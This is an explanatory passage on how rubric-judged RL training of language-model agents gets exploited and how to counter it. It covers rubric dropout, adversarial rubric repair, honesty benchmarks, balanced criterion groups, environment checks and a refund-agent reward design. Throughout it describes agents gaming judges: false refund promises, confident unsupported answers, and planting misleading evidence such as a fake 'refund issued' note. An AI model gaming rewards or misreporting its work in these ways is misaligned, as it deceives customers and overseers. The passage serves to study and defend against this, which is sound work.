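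The same study tested a much simpler measure against long answers. After training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 43% of answers reached a 4,000-character limit. Adding a length penalty to the reward cut this to 0.2%, and the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. Developers can only add such a penalty for an exploit they already know about.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* addresses exploits that developers haven't identified. At each training step, the code ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, but always keeps at least three. Every answer in a group is scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison within the group stays fair. The judge still scores the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

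Dropping criteria during training is meant to stop a trick aimed at one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to seem well organised, from earning reward at every step. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge on benchmarks outside the training data. The table compares training without dropout to training with half of the criteria dropped. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600. Over-credited criteria are those that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

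| Model and field | Dropout | Best reference score | Late reference score | Criteria over-credited late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| 8B, medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| 8B, science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| 8B, science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |
| 4B, medicine | None | 27.9 | 23.2 | 47.1% |
| 4B, medicine | 50% | 28.8 | 26.2 | 41.2% |
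| 4B, science | None | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.7% |
| 4B, science | 50% | 63.4 | 43.7 | 43.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Late in training, the 8B model's score on science questions with dropout is still 10 points below its best score without dropout. Developers who can pay for a reference judge every few steps would therefore gain more by stopping training when the score peaks. Dropout is most useful to those who can't, or who need to keep training for some other reason.

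The mathematics in the paper's appendix helps to explain this limit. Let δₖ be how far an answer is above its group's average on criterion k, and wₖ the criterion's weight. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage with the full rubric is proportional to u = Σ wₖδₖ. If the code drops each criterion with probability f, then

average of u = (1 − f) × u with the full rubric

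variance of u = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Under dropout, the average advantage shrinks but keeps its sign, so a trick that is rewarded under the full rubric is still rewarded on average. Dropout only makes the reward noisier, especially for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The researchers offer this only as an intuition for why the method works.

A long rubric often contains several versions of the same requirement, and a trick can keep earning reward if any one of them remains. If three versions each have an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so all three are dropped 50% of the time. It further improved the late reference scores at every model size in both fields.

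Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric was left. POW3R, which uses the opposite strategy of giving extra weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ most, also did poorly. Its late reference score in medicine was 27.0, compared with 28.2 without any intervention.

Dropout is risky for a short rubric like the shop's. If the code drops honesty at some step, the four refund attempts from earlier (with courtesy on a scale from 0 to 1) score 2.4, 1.9, 2.0 and 1.5. The agent that falsely promised the money then gets an advantage of +0.16, and the one that admitted the failure gets −1.41. Criteria that guard against serious harm should therefore be exempt from dropout.

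### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout leaves the wording of the rubric alone, so it can't add anything that is missing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the gaps before training starts:

1. A language model writes a rubric for the task.
2. An attacker, also a language model, writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect, and names the defect.
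3. The ordinary judge scores the response. If it gets full marks, a separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and serious.
4. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect. The system keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.
5. The attacks continue for up to seven rounds, or until several rounds in a row bring no change.

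In the shop example, the attacker might write an apology that doesn't mention the failed refund until its ninth paragraph. A revised rubric could require the agent to state the failure in its first two sentences.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers of known quality. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without actually writing a bad response. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one benchmark, so the gain doesn't come from simply adding criteria.

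The researchers then trained three small models with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the models' answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, after adjusting for length.

| Policy | Untrained | Original rubrics | Best competing method | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
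| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

The gains over the best competing method are small. Yang and colleagues didn't track how much false credit the policies earned during training, so the evidence that the repairs reduce exploitation is indirect. The method can only repair defects that the quality judge recognises, and the judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

All of these tests used single answers. To attack a rubric for agents in the same way, an attacker would have to produce whole trajectories with real tool results, which takes far more effort. Attacking only the criteria for the closing message would take little effort, because the attacker could write many messages for the same failed refund.

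### Do rubrics reward admitting ignorance?

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) uses attacks to test rubrics, not to repair them. Its benchmark has 169 tasks that ask for a confident conclusion the supplied documents don't support. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for answering "0.0%", as if missing evidence proved that the drug had no effect. That answer scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

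For each task, one model writes a rubric from the question and documents. A strong attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. A judge then scores this answer and a prepared honest one. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a verifier finds that the attacker's answer breaks the task's written honesty conditions.

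Across 150 tasks, the attacker exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 tasks selected for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. On those 45 tasks, the attacker never exploited rubrics based on the tasks' honesty conditions, so the tasks themselves don't make exploitation inevitable.

Asking the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the rates on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, but didn't solve the problem. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons.

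The absolute exploitation rates depend heavily on the verifier. Qin and colleagues used different models to check the same set of 45 rubrics and attacks for dishonesty, and the rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The study didn't train a policy, and its attacker saw the rubric, which a policy in training normally doesn't. The rates therefore show that these rubrics have faults, but not how often a policy would find them during training.

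The shop's agent can face the same situation when the payment system returns "pending" and the honest message is that the refund isn't confirmed yet. A rubric that covers only success and failure might give full marks for a confident "your refund is complete" and deduct points for the correct answer.

### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric repaired before training can still fail to catch an exploit that first appears during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria as training proceeds. A model compares pairs of responses and turns the differences into new criteria, including ones for faults that the original rubric doesn't mention. According to the paper, initial rubrics mostly describe what a good response contains. In its example, the only criterion for a response about testing for carbon dioxide is that it mentions limewater turning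 milky, so a response that adds an irrelevant detail about acids gets the same full score as a focused one.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same imbalance. Comparing the policy's own responses with each other should help correct it, because an unnecessary passage stands out next to a response without one. But these comparisons won't reveal a fault that every response shares, such as a trick that has spread to all of them, so it would make sense to include some responses from an earlier version of the policy.

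*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a research agent. The agent alternates between reasoning and searching the web, and must cite a retrieved passage for every substantial claim.

In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and change the criteria from step to step. A trainable model writes a rubric for each action and uses it to predict a reward. As the agent improves, the researchers continue training this model on the agent's latest attempts. With both open models they trained as agents, ARCO gave the highest number of exact matches with the correct answer on three sets of questions that require several pieces of information.

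Exact matches don't depend on the rubric, so they're good evidence that the agents got better at finding answers, but they don't show whether the reward became harder to exploit. The agents also only had to find information, and an exact match doesn't show whether an agent took a harmful action or described its search dishonestly.

A changing rubric is also harder to audit. An increase in reward may mean that the agent has improved or that the criteria have become easier. A new criterion can also change a judge's scores on the old ones, as the experiments on interference showed. Developers can separate these effects by rescoring a fixed set of old trajectories after each change.

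### Balancing groups of criteria

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) keep the rubric but change how its scores count. They sorted the criteria for chat answers into five groups: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During ordinary GRPO training, the total score kept rising while scores for communication style stagnated and those for conciseness fell. The policy gave up quality on criteria with little weight to gain points on criteria with more.

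Their remedy gives each group the same influence:

1. For every answer, calculate the weighted share of criteria met within each group.
2. Normalise these shares across the answers to the same prompt, one group of criteria at a time, as GDPO does for single criteria.
3. Average the results over the groups that the prompt's rubric covers, then normalise this average across the answers.

Suppose the shop's rubric has eight items on courtesy, one on honesty and one on side effects, all with equal weight. One attempt meets all the courtesy items but fails the other two, so it scores 0.8. Another meets only half the courtesy items but passes the other two, so it scores 0.6. A weighted sum ranks the first attempt higher. With balanced groups, the second attempt wins two of the three comparisons, so its average is +0.33 and the first attempt's is −0.33.

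Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and compared this with rubric dropout, so the table also provides an independent test of dropout. The figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Plain rubric score | Dropout, 30% | Dropout, 50% | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
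| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

The largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, which is scored without a judge. In medicine, where the rubrics' weight was already spread most evenly, balancing did no better than dropout. Answers on Arena-Hard still grew longer during training, but at step 600 they were 13% shorter than with the plain rubric score.

When the researchers averaged the five group scores with equal weight without normalising them first, the Arena-Hard score fell to 64.8, below the plain rubric's score. Groups whose scores varied widely then dominated the total.

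The method depends on how developers define the groups. If the shop split courtesy into tone, warmth and patience, those three groups could together outweigh honesty and side effects. Equal influence also isn't always desirable, since the shop cares more about a cancelled order than about a curt message.

Balancing can't supply a missing criterion either, so Xia and colleagues also added the score of a reward model trained on general preferences. They first statistically removed the part of this score that the rubric groups already predicted, so that the same quality wouldn't count twice. The combination raised the late Arena-Hard score to 79.6. Training on the preference score alone gave 77.1, well above any of the rubric rewards in the table. But Arena-Hard measures a judge's preferences, which favours this kind of reward, and the researchers tested the combination only on chat. An agent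 could still exploit the reward model's biases.

### Checking the environment

Most of the measures so far leave the judge relying on what the agent has written. The environment provides better evidence. If a program can check a criterion, such as whether a refund went through, the judge doesn't have to score it, and the agent gains nothing by persuading the judge that the criterion was met.

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProRe* that such programs are accurate but expensive, because people have to write them for each task. The shop, however, can check every refund against the database with one program. It can also use the program to decide whether the judge's scores count. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, giving credit for brevity only when the answer was correct raised accuracy. But an agent should keep its credit for honesty when it fails, because otherwise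 it would have no reason to admit the failure.

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ProRe*, describe a system for cases where no such program exists. Suppose a phone agent has to take two photos. The screenshots of the camera app may not show whether the phone saved them, so even a careful person couldn't tell from the record. ProRe checks in four steps:

1. A reasoning model works out what should be true after the task and plans a search for it, such as looking for the newest photos in the gallery.
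2. When the first agent has finished, a second agent carries out this search in the same environment.
3. The second agent summarises the original trajectory and its own findings as short claims.
4. The reasoning model discards irrelevant claims, compares the others and decides whether the task succeeded.

Looking for a result is usually easier than producing it. On AndroidWorld, the same agent succeeded in 67% of the searches and 54% of the original tasks. The searches took 6 steps on average, compared with 15 for the original tasks.

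Dai and colleagues tested ProRe on over 3,000 trajectories. ProRe was 93.7% accurate across three phone agents, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the trajectory. Average F1 rose from 63.6 to 83.0, but most of that gain came from one weak agent that succeeded in 7.9% of its attempts. For the other two agents, F1 rose from about 85 to 91.

ProRe also made fewer false acceptances. In a test on one agent's trajectories, the version without search accepted 16% of the failures, while the full version, which repeated its search, accepted 5.5%. The share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted, t − f, rose from 0.77 to 0.90. Giving the second agent only a generic instruction raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, so much of the benefit came from planning the search well. The standard version costs about $0.06 per attempt, or $4,800 for eight attempts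 at each of 10,000 tasks.

These results are on agent trajectories, but Dai and colleagues used the verdicts only to decide when an agent should try again, not to train it. The retries raised one agent's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%. Training would put more pressure on the system. The second agent bases its search on the task, so it may confirm that the duplicate order is gone without ever checking the other order. The agent being judged could also learn to leave misleading evidence, such as a "refund issued" note in the order file. The search should rely on records that this agent can't edit, and the second agent should have read-only access so that it doesn't cause damage itself.

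Dai and colleagues suggest using the same model as both the agent and the searcher, so that the two improve together. This would save work, but both would have the same weaknesses. If the agent misreads a payment screen, the searcher may misread it too.

### A design for the refund agent

For the shop, these findings suggest the following division of work. The combination as a whole is untested.

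| Criterion | Who scores it | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A program checks that the duplicate is cancelled and that the payment system confirms the right refund | 2 points |
| No side effects | A program checks that nothing else in the database changed and that the agent opened no other customer's file | Veto |
| No false statement | Two judges from different developers compare the closing message with the program's findings | Veto if either judge finds one |
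| Clear report | A judge checks that the first two sentences state the outcome, including any failure or uncertainty | 1 point |
| Courtesy | A judge reads only the messages to the customer, in a separate call | Up to 0.25 points |

The four refund attempts then get these results, assuming that A, B and D state the outcome clearly:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean success, curt | 3.1 | +1.61 |
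| B: refund made, wrong order also cancelled | 0 | −0.83 |
| C: refund failed, false promise | 0 | −0.83 |
| D: refund failed, honest about it | 1.125 | +0.05 |

The main protection is a program that checks success. Suppose the judges miss a share m of the false promises. A polite false promise that they miss gets 1.25 points, for clarity and courtesy, while an honest admission gets 1.125. False promises then score higher on average than honest admissions only if m is above 90%. If a judge also scored success and marked the false promise as a success, the promise would get 3.25 points, and the threshold for m would fall to 35%.

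The judges' task is also easier than in most of the studies, because the program gives them the payment error and they don't have to find it in a long trajectory. They should still look for other false statements, such as an invented delivery date, and may need parts of the record to do so. If the payment company doesn't offer the shop a reliable data feed, a read-only agent like ProRe's could look up the refund on the payment company's website.

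The side-effects veto makes agents more cautious. An honest agent that gives up at once still earns about 1.125 points. If trying causes damage 10% of the time, giving up earns more on average than trying when the chance of success is below about 6%. This threshold seems reasonable for refunds, but the shop can raise the points for success if the agent gives up too easily.

Before training, the shop should attack the criteria for the closing message, with refunds that succeeded, failed or are still pending. It should test the programs as well, by planting damage in a copy of the database. During training, people should audit three kinds of attempts:

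- a random sample of failed attempts, where the agent has most reason to mislead. If 1% contain a false promise that the judges missed, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.
- attempts on which the two honesty judges disagree, which may reveal an unclear criterion or a fault in one judge.
- high-scoring attempts from early and late in training, side by side, to find phrases or habits that have spread.

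The auditors' verdicts shouldn't feed directly into the reward, because the team needs a measure that the policy hasn't been trained against. If the auditors find an exploit, the team should fix the check or criterion and resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread. A policy that already uses the exploit in most attempts produces few legitimate attempts for training to reinforce.
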